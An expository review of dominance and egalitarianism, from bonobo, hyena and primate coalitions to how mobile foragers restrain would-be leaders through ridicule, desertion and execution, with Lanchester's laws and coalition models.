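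Male bonobos may fight more often than male chimpanzees because their fights are less dangerous. In the Hawk-Dove game, a simple model of fighting, two animals compete for a prize worth V. A Hawk always fights, while a Dove gives way to a Hawk and splits the prize with another Dove. When two Hawks meet, one wins V and the other loses C through injury. If C is greater than V, the two strategies do equally well when a fraction V/C of the animals are Hawks, so doubling C halves the share of Hawks. A male chimpanzee who starts a fight may face his rival's allies as well, which makes C larger. He may also need that rival's help against neighbouring communities. Mouginot and her colleagues suggest this explanation but did not measure how much males lose by fighting.

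Other comparisons give conflicting results on which species is more aggressive. Male chimpanzees at Kalinzu in Uganda had more contact aggression than male bonobos at Wamba, the reverse of the pattern at Gombe and Kokolopori. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 bonobo groups and 9 chimpanzee groups in European zoos and found no overall difference in aggression between the species. Groups of the same species varied widely, and the most and the least aggressive groups were both bonobos. Female bonobos were more aggressive towards males than female chimpanzees were, as in the wild. Zoo groups have no hostile neighbours and can't split up as wild communities do, so the result may not fully apply to wild populations.

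The two species still differ more clearly in killing. Chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring communities and sometimes of their own. Bryon told reporters that bonobos never or rarely kill members of their own group, and CNA's *Are bonobos truly the peaceful counterparts to chimps?* mentions one instance reported in 2025.

Male rank in bonobos also depends partly on females. In two of the five communities with detailed data, and possibly a third, the highest-ranking males lived alongside their mothers. Female support thus raises some males above others and also protects females from males. Females hold many of the high ranks in the bonobo dominance hierarchy, but female coalitions do not prevent individuals from ranking above the rest.

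### Social support in hyenas and monkeys

Female spotted hyenas usually dominate males. Vullioud, Davidian and colleagues (2018), in *Social support drives female dominance in the spotted hyaena*, proposed that this depends more on social support than on strength, although females are slightly heavier. They analysed 4,133 hostile interactions among 748 hyenas from eight clans in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater. They used an algorithm based on kinship and past behaviour to predict which animal in each pair every other clan member would back. The animal with more potential support won almost every time, and sex and body mass had negligible effects once the researchers allowed for this. Leibniz-IZW's *The power of social support* explains that males usually leave their birth clan and lose their allies. In clans with many males who had stayed, males won almost as often as females.

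McCormick, Laubach and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating drivers of female dominance in the spotted hyena*, reached a different conclusion from 30 years of observing three clans in Kenya. They recorded whether another hyena actually joined an attack. Females easily dominated immigrant males without help, and males who attacked females were more likely to receive help than females who attacked. These findings alone do not contradict the Tanzanian study, because an animal may give way to an opponent whose relatives could help, even if they don't. However, males who had stayed in their birth clan also had relatives nearby, yet they were still more likely than females to submit when attacked, which is harder to reconcile with that study. Sex differences in aggression and submission therefore probably matter alongside support.

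Support from other females may also account for some of the evidence for the winner-loser explanation. In vervet monkeys, females have more power over males in groups with a larger proportion of males, as DomWorld predicts. But *Dynamics of Intersexual Dominance and Adult Sex-Ratio in Wild Vervet Monkeys* reports that females in such groups also received more help from other females when they fought males (P = 0.005, four groups).

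### Coalitions and power across primates

Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*, compared 121 species and found that strict dominance by either sex was uncommon. Among 151 populations with counts of contests between the sexes, males won more than 90% of contests in 25 populations and females did so in 20. The other 106 fell in between, a wide range that includes populations in which males won 85% of contests. In group-living species, females won an average of only 18%.

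Across species, females did not dominate males more often where they formed coalitions. Female dominance was more common where females controlled their own mating, where the sexes were similar in size and where females competed strongly with one another. These findings do not necessarily contradict the bonobo study, because Huchard and colleagues compared species according to whether females are known to form coalitions, while Surbeck and colleagues compared bonobo communities according to how often females form them. Unreliable fertility signals may have weakened male control in all bonobos long ago, and coalitions may now account for the differences between communities. Surbeck and colleagues consider such an evolutionary role for mating possible, and their null result for swellings does not rule it out.

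In *Socioecology, but not cognition, predicts male coalitions across primates*, Bissonnette, Franz and colleagues (2014) compared 86 groups from 38 species. They found that male coalitions were more common where groups had more males and where males competed less intensely in direct contests. In intensely competitive groups, males may tolerate one another too little to cooperate, and a dominant male may be more likely to retaliate. The researchers found no link between male coalitions and either brain volume or relative neocortex size, even though coalitions seem to require intelligence, because an animal must keep track of how others get on with one another.

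Brain size is a crude measure of social skill, and only males were covered, but the study is still evidence against the idea that greater intelligence alone leads the weak to combine against the strong. Animals also need enough potential allies and a reasonable chance of surviving the attempt.

### Why bonobos may differ

Most explanations of how bonobos came to differ from chimpanzees start with food. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* describes one version, in which bonobo forests have a larger and steadier food supply. This lets females stay together all year, while female chimpanzees often have to search alone when fruit is scarce. Better-fed females also have longer and more frequent fertile periods, so fewer males compete for each fertile female. Females can then choose less aggressive males and join forces against the others. Some researchers add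 that bonobos face fewer predators, or that they do not share their forests with gorillas, which compete with chimpanzees for food.

Each step is plausible, but the whole sequence remains a hypothesis. *Attractiveness of female sexual signaling predicts differences in female grouping patterns* found that changes in food had little influence on how bonobos grouped, and that the attraction of sexually swollen females better explained why bonobo females spend more time together. That study estimated food from the time animals spent feeding, so it is not decisive either. There is also only one pair of species to compare, and the two live on opposite sides of the Congo River and differ in many ways at once.

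The self-domestication hypothesis extends the food account by proposing that selection against aggressive males made bonobos gentler in general, much as breeding tamed dogs. The high rates of fighting among male bonobos do not fit a general reduction in aggression. Brian Hare, who helped develop the hypothesis, told The New York Times (2024) that parts of it "clearly need refinement", but argued that the absence of killing still sets bonobos apart. Selection may have reduced the most severe violence, or aggression towards females, without reducing ordinary fights between males.

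## How mobile foragers keep would-be leaders in check

Mobile foragers mostly live without a dominant leader, whereas the chimpanzees at Arnhem replaced each alpha male they overthrew. For much of the twentieth century, anthropologists explained this by the way foragers live, since people who carry everything they own can't differ much in wealth. Christopher Boehm, an anthropologist who had also watched wild chimpanzees at Gombe, thought that followers deliberately prevent anyone from becoming dominant.

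### Boehm's argument that equality is deliberate

Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, argued against explanations of equality that he called automatic because they would work whether or not anybody wanted equality. A P2P Foundation page of the same name, which excerpts the article, includes his long list of them. Among these explanations are that nomads cannot pile up goods, that bands whose members keep changing give nobody time to build up authority, that herders' fortunes rise and fall with their cattle, and that gambling moves goods around in some societies.

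Boehm objected that each explanation covers only some egalitarian peoples. Most of these peoples are not foragers, many stay in one place, and only some gamble. But they all live in small local groups and disapprove of bossiness, and Boehm concluded that this disapproval keeps leaders weak.

The list alone does not establish this, because several circumstances could each produce equality. Small group size might also be enough, since a leader of thirty people has few supporters to reward. Boehm therefore needed direct evidence that followers intentionally restrain their leaders.

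Christopher Boehm looked for evidence that followers deliberately control their leaders in ethnographies of 48 societies, from small foraging bands to more settled groups. He found that followers restrained leaders through public opinion, criticism, ridicule and disobedience, and in extreme cases removed or killed them. He counted only cases in which people seemed to do this intentionally. For example, he excluded the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed supposed sorcerers, because the anthropologist who knew them best doubted that they consciously singled out aggressive men.

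A survey of ethnographies can show that levelling is widespread, but it depends on what ethnographers noticed. Boehm thought that control of leaders could become so routine that a visitor would hardly see it, because leaders who expect resistance restrain themselves. That is plausible, but it means that a society with no reported levelling does not count against his view. The survey also cannot show that levelling causes equality, since people in many hierarchical societies mock and disobey their rulers too.

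Boehm assumed that humans want to dominate as much as other apes do. Course notes on his work from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville sum up the motive as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." If one man ruled a camp of ten men, the other nine would be under him, so most men do better to give up a small chance of ruling in return for not being ruled. The strongest man may prefer to take his chances, but the others outnumber him.

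### Sanctions from ridicule to expulsion

The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, called the !Kung in older books, start keeping a man in check before he has done anything wrong. Richard Lee, an anthropologist who lived with them in the 1960s, learned that a hunter who had killed a large animal should come home quietly and say he had seen nothing much. The people who went to help him carry the meat would complain about walking so far for a bag of bones, and he was supposed to agree. Lee discovered the custom when he bought a fat ox for a Christmas feast and one person after another told him it was too thin to feed anybody.

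*How Hunter-Gatherers Maintained Their Egalitarian Ways* (2022) quotes an elder who told Lee why the Ju/'hoansi insulted a hunter's meat. He said that people "refuse one who boasts" because his pride may some day lead him to kill somebody, so they call his meat worthless to "cool his heart". The Ju/'hoansi thus treated pride as an early sign of violence, and they mocked the men with the most reason to feel superior, though they still ate the meat.

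If teasing fails, a band may ignore the offender. Jean Briggs, an anthropologist who lived with an Inuit group in northern Canada in the 1960s, lost her temper with visiting fishermen who had damaged one of the group's canoes and wanted to borrow another. Her hosts, who regarded anger as dangerous and childish, avoided her for about three months, though they remained polite and kept giving her food. Briggs was not trying to lead anyone, but her case shows how much isolation can hurt someone who depends on a small group for company.

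Followers can also ignore a leader's orders. Paul Le Jeune, a French Jesuit who spent the winter of 1633–34 with Innu hunters in what is now Quebec, reported that they laughed at their chiefs and obeyed them only when they felt like it, however long the chiefs talked. They also reproached the French for fearing French captains. His account predates modern anthropology by more than two centuries, so no anthropological theory about egalitarian foragers can have shaped it.

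People who can live with another group can leave a bad leader. Claude Lévi-Strauss, who visited the Nambikwara of Brazil in 1938, found that a chief led his band through the dry season, when it moved in search of food, but had no power to coerce anyone. If he demanded too much, took too many women for himself or failed to find food, families left for a band with a better reputation. A chief who lost enough families had to give up and join another band.

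A group can also threaten to make the offender leave. The Mbuti of the Congo hunted by joining their families' nets into a long arc and driving animals into it. Colin Turnbull, who lived with them in the 1950s, described how a man named Cephu secretly set his net in front of the others to catch the first animals. When the camp confronted him, he said he deserved a better place because he was the chief of his own band. Another man answered that the Mbuti had no chiefs, so Cephu could take his band and be a chief somewhere else. Cephu's few families could not hunt well with nets on their own, so he apologised and gave up the meat.

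In some societies, people kill a man who keeps trying to dominate others after milder sanctions fail. Most sanctions are much easier and safer to impose, since nobody has to win a fight to laugh at a hunter or ignore an order.

Thomson and colleagues sorted 666 observations from ethnographies of their four African groups to see how regularly foragers use such methods. They found six mechanisms that maintain equality: moving camp, open access to food and information, sharing, leaders who cannot coerce, decisions by consensus, and enforcement of norms. In three of the groups, people formed coalitions with a shared moral purpose to suppress anyone who acted superior. The fourth group, which stored more and put more labour into later returns, used fewer levelling methods.

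These findings support Boehm's account for some African foragers, but not for foragers everywhere. Thomson and colleagues first searched records of 73 hunter-gatherer cultures worldwide. The first 400 paragraphs they coded described hierarchy more often than equality, though their search terms, which included "social stratification", may have favoured such descriptions. They then concentrated on Africa, partly because its foragers are among the most consistently egalitarian.

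### Why immediate-return foragers can refuse

People can safely ridicule or desert someone only if they don't depend on that person. James Woodburn's 1982 article *Egalitarian Societies* explains what gives the Hadza, the Ju/'hoansi, the Mbuti and a few Asian peoples this independence. Their immediate-return economies use simple tools that any adult can make or obtain.

Boats, fish weirs, beehives and stores of dried fish are typical assets in delayed-return economies. Woodburn also included the rights that men in some societies hold over female relatives, whom they can give in marriage. A man who has built a weir needs others to respect his claim to the catch and to provide their labour again next season. A young man without a weir or a wife needs the goodwill of someone who controls weirs or marriages, and an elder who controls these assets can use that need to make people obey him.

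Immediate-return foragers avoid this dependence partly by moving. A Hadza man who quarrels with a neighbour can go to another camp without giving a reason, and he can find food there as easily as before. Since people must carry whatever they own, constant movement also limits how much anyone can accumulate. *James Woodburn (1934–2022)*, an obituary from the association of British social anthropologists (ASA), stresses that people in these societies did not depend on specific others for access to resources. Woodburn's foragers behave much like Boehm's rebels against bossy leaders, but Woodburn's account also shows why people can rebel without losing access to food.

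A successful hunter who gives meat away might build up debts and turn his debtors into followers, as ambitious men do in many farming societies. Demand sharing makes this difficult because the receivers ask for their share, often loudly, and treat it as their due. They owe the hunter little gratitude and may never give him anything in return. If he refuses too often, they publicly call him stingy and keep asking.

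Some researchers describe demand sharing as tolerated theft. Once a hunter has eaten his fill, another kilogram of meat that will soon rot is worth little to him but a great deal to a hungry neighbour. The neighbour will therefore go to more trouble to get it than the hunter will to keep it. On this account, hunters need not value equality for demand sharing to occur. It works best for large kills that people cannot store, and much less well for small items that a person can eat alone or hide.

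Gambling also circulated durable goods among the Hadza without making anyone a patron. Woodburn described how men gambled for metal-headed arrows, knives and other valued objects, and how others pressed a big winner to keep playing until he had lost much of what he had won.

Woodburn claimed that immediate-return societies "systematically eliminate distinctions" of wealth, power and status, other than those between the sexes (quoted in P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies*). This is too strong for some of his cases. In some groups with open access to food, people still control their relatives' marriages, and Thomson and colleagues also point to control over land. In *Are immediate-return strategies adaptive?*, Layton (2005) objects that "delayed return" combines separate things, such as technology and territoriality, each of which suits particular environments.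 For instance, a group might invest in elaborate fishing gear without defending a territory, and the two need not have the same effect on rank.

### Equality as insurance against bad luck

Another explanation is that equality helps people cope with the risks of foraging. Large game is hard to catch, and a successful hunter brings home more than his family can eat. Suppose a hunter has a one-in-ten chance of a kill on any day. If he relied only on his own kills, he would go a week without meat about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). If five such hunters shared every kill and their luck was independent, the chance of a week without meat would fall to about 2.5% (0.9³⁵).

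The evidence does not fit well with the simple idea that foragers share food as insurance. McCall and Widerquist (2015), in *The Evolution of Equality*, review studies in which the best foragers gave away more food over time than they received. Many of these studies also found that sharing made little noticeable difference to how well these foragers or their relatives ate. The insurance seems to be worth less to a good hunter than the food he gives away. One response is that he also benefits by showing potential mates and partners that he is skilled and willing to follow the rules.

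McCall and Widerquist keep the risk explanation but apply it to larger areas and longer periods. Sharing within a camp cannot help when all its hunters fail at once, as in a drought. The Ju/'hoansi prepare for such years through *hxaro*, a system of gift exchange with partners in distant places, whom a family can join when its own land fails. These networks depend on people continuing to give, so the Ju/'hoansi have strict norms against hoarding and arrogance, and rituals to relieve the resulting tension.

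On this view, flexible groups and open access to food and weapons are enough for weak egalitarianism, in which differences in rank and wealth are small and nobody enforces equality very hard. Strong egalitarianism, with forceful levelling and extensive gift networks, develops where foraging is riskier. McCall and Widerquist place the Ju/'hoansi, the most famous example of mocking a hunter's meat, at the strong extreme, so they may be among the least typical foragers.

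Comparisons within the Kalahari fit this view. Elizabeth Cashdan found in 1980 that the ǁGana, who kept goats and stored melons as a reserve of food and water, had larger differences in wealth than their neighbours. But goats and melons are also property that people can withhold, so Woodburn's theory predicts the same result. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare groups that face different risks but store equally little.

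The risk of food shortages also explains sharing better than it explains the lack of rulers. A strong man could collect everyone's meat, hand it out in bad weeks and keep a large share for himself, and his followers might still eat better than they would alone. An explanation of why this doesn't happen still has to include people's ability to resist him or leave.

### Does the group dominate, or does each person resist?

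*Current Anthropology* published Boehm's article with comments from other anthropologists, some of whom resisted his interpretation. Boehm later mentioned this resistance, along with a scholarly habit of imagining early humans as "just naturally equal", and wrote that his general hypothesis had since become widely accepted.

David Erdal and Andrew Whiten raised a more specific objection in the same journal in 1994. They thought "reverse dominance hierarchy" overstated the group's role and preferred "counterdominance", meaning that each person resists being dominated and watches that nobody takes more than a fair share. Equality could then arise from many separate acts of resistance, without a group jointly dominating anyone.

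In the ethnographic cases, people resist leaders both individually and collectively. The Innu who ignored a chief and the Nambikwara families who left one did not need to coordinate. The Mbuti who confronted Cephu did act together, and shunning works only if nearly everyone joins in. Thomson and colleagues likewise found both a search for personal autonomy and coordinated action in the African groups they studied. A person can refuse or leave without persuading anyone else, whereas joint sanctions fail if the offender can win over enough of the camp.

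### Self-interest and the inequalities that remain

Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden explain relative equality without assuming that people want it. They argue that it results from people seeking food, status and autonomy for themselves, and they list six processes by which most people get these things: demand sharing, risk-pooling, levelling of status, building a reputation for generosity, deciding by consensus, and moving between camps.

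Self-interest can drive each of these practices. Someone who demands meat wants to eat, and someone who belittles a hunter does not want to be his inferior. A generous man may gain friends or a wife. Consensus protects everyone from decisions they hate, and a person who moves away from a bully mainly improves his own life. The demands and mockery are therefore not evidence that anyone values equality for its own sake.

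One difficulty is that status and autonomy are broad motives. If wanting not to be ruled counts as self-interest, so does almost any act of levelling, even by someone who sincerely thinks domination is wrong. The clearest evidence against pure self-interest would be people who restrain a bully who threatens only others, even though they lose something by doing so and gain no reputation. Ordinary ethnographic reports seldom contain enough detail to show this.

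The account explains why the same societies can be equal in some respects and unequal in others. People in a camp that shares meat evenly still differ in skill. In 2004 the anthropologist Eric Alden Smith reviewed five small-scale societies, including the Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi, and found that good hunters tended to have more children than poor ones. Ridicule may keep a good hunter from giving orders without removing this advantage. Older people may have more influence because they know more about water, plants or ritual.

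Some people are also less able to leave than others. Meliou and Ramoglou argue in a 2026 commentary that childcare, physical weakness or a lack of relatives elsewhere can stop a person from moving even where the environment makes moving easy. Consensus also gives more weight to people with the right age, sex, relatives or reputation, and people with few ties have fewer people to ask for food. These disadvantages can combine, so a young woman without kin nearby may be in a much weaker position than her sex or age alone would suggest. The commentary contains no new data, but its point about leaving follows from the logic of outside options.

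The position of women is the best test of this reasoning, because the classic accounts largely leave it out. Boehm used "egalitarian" to describe relations among adult men, and Woodburn excluded relations between the sexes from his claim about equality. Woodburn did say that women have far more independence in immediate-return societies than in delayed-return ones, as one would expect where women can gather their own food and live with their relatives. A woman with small children and no kin in another camp would find it harder to leave, so her husband may be able to control her even in a society where no man can control another man.

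## How weapons and group killing made the strong vulnerable

Ridicule and shunning can fail against a man whom everyone fears, because whoever speaks up first may be the next person he attacks. In his 1999 book *Hierarchy in the Forest*, Boehm calls a period when such a man dominates the camp a domination episode. While it lasts, the camp has an ordinary dominance hierarchy with one man at the top. Boehm argues that if people are too frightened to criticise, expel or desert him, they can regain their freedom only by killing him. If they have weapons and can plan together, they can kill even a much stronger man.

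### Why weapons reduce the advantage of strength

Woodburn noted in 1982 how easily one Hadza man could kill another. Hadza men own lethal weapons for hunting large game, so any of them can ambush a man he fears or attack him in his sleep, and the victim's strength won't protect him from an arrow he doesn't see. The attacker runs little risk if he acts efficiently.

*Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* explains why clubs and sharp sticks would have had such a large effect. Horns, teeth and muscles evolve slowly, and animals evolve defences against them at about the same pace, so a small advantage in weight or experience is often enough to settle who gives way. People could learn to use a club much faster than they could evolve thicker skulls. Low-ranking males could then badly wound the strongest male, especially by surprise, so every male had reason to fear the others, a deterrent that works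 even if nobody cooperates.

Paul Bingham, a biologist at Stony Brook University, added cooperation to the argument in *Human uniqueness* (1999). An animal that punishes a cheat usually has to come within reach of the cheat's teeth, even if it has allies. People who throw stones can strike together from a distance, so each of them runs little risk. This lets them deter those who take from joint efforts without contributing, and unrelated people can then cooperate on a large scale. The blog post *throwing stones to kill from distance* (2018) gives a similar summary of Bingham's later work with Joanne Souza. Bingham also used the theory to explain human intelligence and the growth of political units, which is a lot to attribute to one ability.

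### Lanchester's two laws

In 1916, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how numbers and fighting ability decide battles. *Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay, 2015) applied these equations to human evolution.

Suppose *m* fighters, each with effectiveness *a*, meet *n* fighters, each with effectiveness *b*. If they fight a series of duels, the same number of people on each side are fighting at any moment, and extra fighters have to wait their turn. The first side wins if

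*am* > *bn*

This is the linear law. If everyone can strike at once, each side loses fighters at a rate that depends on how many opponents are still fighting:

d*m*/d*t* = −*bn* and d*n*/d*t* = −*am*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *am*² − *bn*² stays constant during the fight. The first side therefore wins if

*am*² > *bn*²

Under the square law, the larger side has two advantages, because it deals more blows and spreads the blows it receives over more people.

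To match *n* equally effective opponents, a lone fighter (*m* = 1) must be *n* times as effective as each of them in duels, and *n*² times as effective if they attack together. With five opponents, those figures are 5 and 25. The last two columns of the table below show each attacker's chance of dying if the lone man is only as effective as each of them and they fight until he is dead.

| Attackers | Effectiveness needed in duels | Effectiveness needed against a joint attack | Each attacker's risk in duels | Each attacker's risk in a joint attack |
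|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 33% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 0.5% |

Everyone in a camp would benefit from a bully's death, but each would prefer that somebody else do the killing. Volunteers are therefore much easier to find when each attacker faces a 2% risk than when each faces a 20% risk.

These laws are approximations, and they are least accurate for small numbers of fighters. The equations treat each side as a quantity that shrinks smoothly, but a single man is either alive or dead. If one blow kills and blows land at random moments, a lone man must be about 6.7 times as effective as each of five opponents to have an even chance of beating them in successive duels, and about 20 times as effective if they attack together. The difference between the two kinds of fight is still large, but the figures of 5 and 25 are only rough. Those figures are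 more accurate when a fighter can absorb many blows before he falls.

Johnson and MacKay also found little support for the square law in records of modern battles, whose results are usually closer to the linear law. An outnumbered army can retreat to a narrow pass or fight shoulder to shoulder, so that only some of the enemy can reach it. A lone man has nobody to stand beside him, so the square law may describe a small ambush better than a large battle.

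Without weapons, only three or four people can attack one victim at once. Weapons that work from a distance remove this limit. Among the Mae Enga of New Guinea, an alert man can dodge a single arrow shot from more than a few dozen yards away, but he is in real danger when many arrows are shot at him together.

### How often foragers killed bullies

The best-documented executions Boehm describes come from the Arctic. Inuit communities agreed to kill men who had murdered repeatedly, and often gave the task to a male relative of the offender so that no kinsman would seek revenge. In Alaska, communities put people to death for witchcraft, a brutal temperament or persistent adultery. Peter Freuchen, who lived among the Inuit, described a bully in a colony of outcasts who took two other men's wives and taunted one of the husbands. One of the husbands and an accomplice eventually killed him.

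Australian groups also killed aggressive men who tried to dominate others. The Iliaura handed over a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic to an Arunta party that had come for revenge, and let them kill him.

Richard Lee collected accounts of 22 killings among the Ju/'hoansi, few of which were executions. He wrote that a community might agree to kill "extremely aggressive men". In one case people attacked a repeat killer in daylight with little preparation, and he was not the only casualty. Killing a dangerous man therefore carried little risk for the attackers only if they planned it well.

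Boehm searched scores of ethnographies and found only a few dozen usable reports of levelling, some of which described executions. The reports of executions came from the Arctic, other parts of North America, Australia and Africa. He suspected that foragers in Asia and South America also carried out executions, but he had few detailed reports from those regions. Many of the accounts were stories told to visitors about the past, and fear of colonial courts may have ended or hidden the practice. Boehm accepted that he had too few cases for statistics.

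The motives are also mixed, since people who execute a murderer may want revenge or safety without objecting to having leaders. The cases show that foragers on several continents sometimes killed men who terrorised them, but nobody knows how often this happened or how many bullies survived.

### Why planning matters as much as weapons

Chimpanzees also gang up on males in their own communities, but these attacks do not eliminate the alpha position. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, argues that chimpanzees cannot plan such attacks because planning requires language. He examined 13 severe gang attacks, seven of them fatal, that Boehm had listed as evidence that chimpanzees, like humans, single out bullies. Alpha males were among the attackers in six cases and were the victims in only three, and whichever male held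 the top rank afterwards had led the attack. In four of the five attacks that observers saw from the beginning, the victim had approached his attackers, so they had apparently not gone looking for him.

At Mahale in Tanzania, an alpha male chimpanzee called Pimu bit a rival during grooming and the two fought. Four other males arrived about nine minutes later, after the rival had left, and attacked the wounded Pimu on and off for more than two hours. Pimu died, and Alofu, who had led the attack, became the new alpha. Wrangham sees Alofu as an opportunist who took advantage of Pimu's weakened state.

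Chimpanzees can raid a neighbouring community without discussing whom to attack, because every male there is an enemy. Plotting against a member of one's own group is harder, because the plotters must agree on a victim, make sure his friends will not help him, and keep the plan from him. People can do this by talking, and by sounding each other out privately first. Wrangham calls this targeted conspiratorial killing and knows of no other vertebrate that does it.

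Thirteen attacks are a small sample, and observers knew of three only from their aftermath. But the comparison explains why the weaker males at Arnhem and Mahale helped replace an alpha but did not end the alpha role. In *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, Boehm suggests that language and hunting weapons together made planned rebellion fairly safe. He adds that one successful revolt could have inspired others, since neighbouring bands visited each other and would have heard about it.

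### Did executions make humans less aggressive?

Wrangham thinks such killings changed human nature. He distinguishes reactive aggression, an impulsive response to a threat or insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned. If groups repeatedly killed men who could not control their tempers, those men would have left fewer descendants, and reactive aggression would have declined over generations. The ability to plan violence need not have declined, since the executioners relied on it. This is a human version of the self-domestication hypothesis about bonobos.

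The evidence for selection against reactive aggression in humans is mostly skeletal. Domesticated mammals tend to have smaller bodies, shorter faces, smaller teeth, smaller brains and less difference between the sexes than their wild ancestors. The earliest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and already have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brow ridges than earlier humans. Faces later became narrower and skeletons lighter. Brains shrank only in the last 30,000 years or so, and researchers dispute what that means. Wrangham infers that this selection began shortly before 300,000 years ago and has continued for at least 12,000 generations.

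The genetic evidence concerns neural crest cells, which help form the face and other tissues in an embryo. One hypothesis is that breeding for tameness reduces the number or movement of these cells, which would explain why so many tame animals have short faces and white patches. Wrangham cites laboratory tests in which lower activity of the gene BAZ1B slowed the cells' formation and migration. Comparisons with Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct relatives, also suggest that neural crest genes changed in modern humans.

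Bones and genes cannot show what caused the selection. Smaller faces and teeth may have separate causes, as many anthropologists have traditionally thought. There is also no direct evidence that fighting declined, because skull injuries are about equally common in Neanderthal and early modern human fossils, at around 5%. Wrangham's main comparison among wild animals is the bonobo, which has a shorter face and smaller teeth than the chimpanzee. But male bonobos fight often, so a domesticated-looking skull may be a poor guide to how often males fight.

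The supposed cause cannot be measured either. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* (Del Savio and Mameli, 2020) quotes Wrangham's own concession that past rates of execution are impossible to quantify.

### Uncertain dates and rival explanations

Wrangham and Bingham disagree about timing. If stone-throwing made humans cooperative, the change could have begun millions of years ago, but thrown stones are hard to tell from others. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, considers weapons probably too early to explain a change found only in *Homo sapiens*. Spears seemed to be about 400,000 years old, and the earliest known arrows only 60,000 to 70,000, so no new weapon appeared at the time of that change.

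The spear date came mainly from Schöningen in Germany, but archaeologists have since redated those spears to about 300,000 years ago and then, in 2025, to about 200,000. A broken wooden spear point from Clacton in England still seems to be about 400,000 years old, so Wrangham's objection holds, but with less evidence. Researchers also disagree about whether early spears were for throwing, and *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* notes that they may have been too heavy.

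Wrangham's own account has a similar difficulty. Language leaves no fossils, and he acknowledges that nobody has explained why the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* would have spoken better than Neanderthals before self-domestication began. Some researchers think self-domestication came first, and that gentler people could spend more time together and so develop language.

Wrangham's 2019 review also covers seven explanations that depend on neither weapons nor conspiracy. For example, women may have preferred less aggressive men, or larger brains may have brought more self-control. Men are relatively short in societies where women have higher status, which fits the idea that women's choices reduced selection for aggressive men. Wrangham replies that a violent man could have ignored those choices, as male chimpanzees and baboons often do. He thinks any explanation must include something that stopped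 the best fighters from taking what they wanted.

Del Savio and Mameli suggest that ostracism could have cut aggressive men off from food and mates without anyone killing them. Wrangham doubts that this would work without a threat of death behind it, but nobody has shown that it couldn't, and an outcast in the Arctic could starve. Execution and ostracism may both have contributed, but the fossils cannot show how much each did.

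### Weapons can also help a tyrant

A bully can use the same weapons that protect a camp from him. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* assumes that individuals would first use new weapons to raise their own rank. Some of Boehm's cases fit that assumption. In Greenland, a physically powerful shaman killed repeatedly while the rest of his group treated him with great respect. Nobody had stopped him by the time the observers' record ended. Boehm supposed that somebody eventually did, but had no evidence of it.

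A small gang that stays together can also benefit from the square law. Fifteen villagers who fight together have a strength of 15² = 225, against 5² = 25 for five armed men. But if the five catch the villagers one at a time, each encounter reduces their strength by only 1² = 1, and after all fifteen they still have a strength of 10, equal to about three men. A tyrant therefore needs followers and must keep his opponents from joining forces, which is difficult in a forager camp because households gossip and visit each other often.

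The villagers also need weapons about as good as the tyrant's. Better equipment may make one man 25 times as effective as another, which muscle alone will not do. In 1867, 26 American soldiers and a few civilians held off about a thousand Sioux warriors from behind a ring of wagons in Wyoming. The defenders had new breech-loading rifles, and the warriors had to attack on foot through a narrow ravine, where those at the back could not shoot. Hadza men have no such imbalance, because each can make or obtain a bow as deadly as anyone else's.

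## Models of how despotism gives way to equality

Foragers restrain bullies even though each person would rather leave the risk to somebody else. Several researchers have built mathematical models to find out when individuals who care only about their own success would take that risk. The models differ in what their agents know and can do, and in the conditions that lead to equality.

### Coalitions of lower-ranking males

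Pandit and van Schaik (2003), in *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males*, began with monkeys. Their agents are males in a fixed rank order, and a male's payoff is his chance of fathering the group's young. Each male gets a fixed fraction less than the male just above him:

*xᵢ* = (1 − *b*) *xᵢ₋₁*

Here *xᵢ* is the payoff of the male at rank *i*, and *b* measures how much conditions let the top male monopolise mating. He fathers every infant if *b* is 1, while all males get about the same payoff if it is close to 0. The value of *b* is lower when there are many females or when females are fertile at the same time, because one male cannot guard them all.

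In one model, males can form coalitions, and a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' payoffs. A coalition succeeds if it is stronger than the top male and no member loses by joining. A successful coalition makes payoffs more equal but leaves ranks unchanged.

In a group of 11 males with *b* at 0.2, the top male fathers 21.9% of the young, the next 17.5%, and so on down to 2.3%. The bottom five together have 19.3%, too little to beat the top male, but the bottom six have 26.5%, which is enough. If their attacks made payoffs as equal as they would be with *b* at 0.1, the top male's share would fall to 14.6% and the sixth male's would rise from 7.2% to 8.6%. The third male's share would fall from 14.0% to 11.8%, so he has no reason to join. Males of middle and low rank therefore do the levelling.

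No such coalition can succeed if *b* is a half or more. At exactly a half, the shares are about 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, and the lower males' shares never add up to the top male's, however many join.

Baboons fit this prediction. In southern Africa, top males father most of the young and males do not form coalitions, while in East Africa rank matters less and coalitions are common. Bissonnette and colleagues likewise found more male coalitions in primate groups with less intense contests. But successful coalitions also make mating more equal, so observers cannot easily measure what *b* would have been without them.

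The predicted coalitions are too large. In simulated groups of 11, the most common size was six, whereas real baboon coalitions average between two and three males. Pandit and van Schaik added a coordination penalty of 0.004 for every pair of members. Six males make 15 pairs, so each would lose 0.06, nearly all of the sixth male's 0.072 in the example above. The penalty shrank the coalitions but filled them with the lowest-ranking males, while most real members rank in the middle. They concluded that something else, perhaps a shortage of suitable partners, keeps baboon coalitions small.

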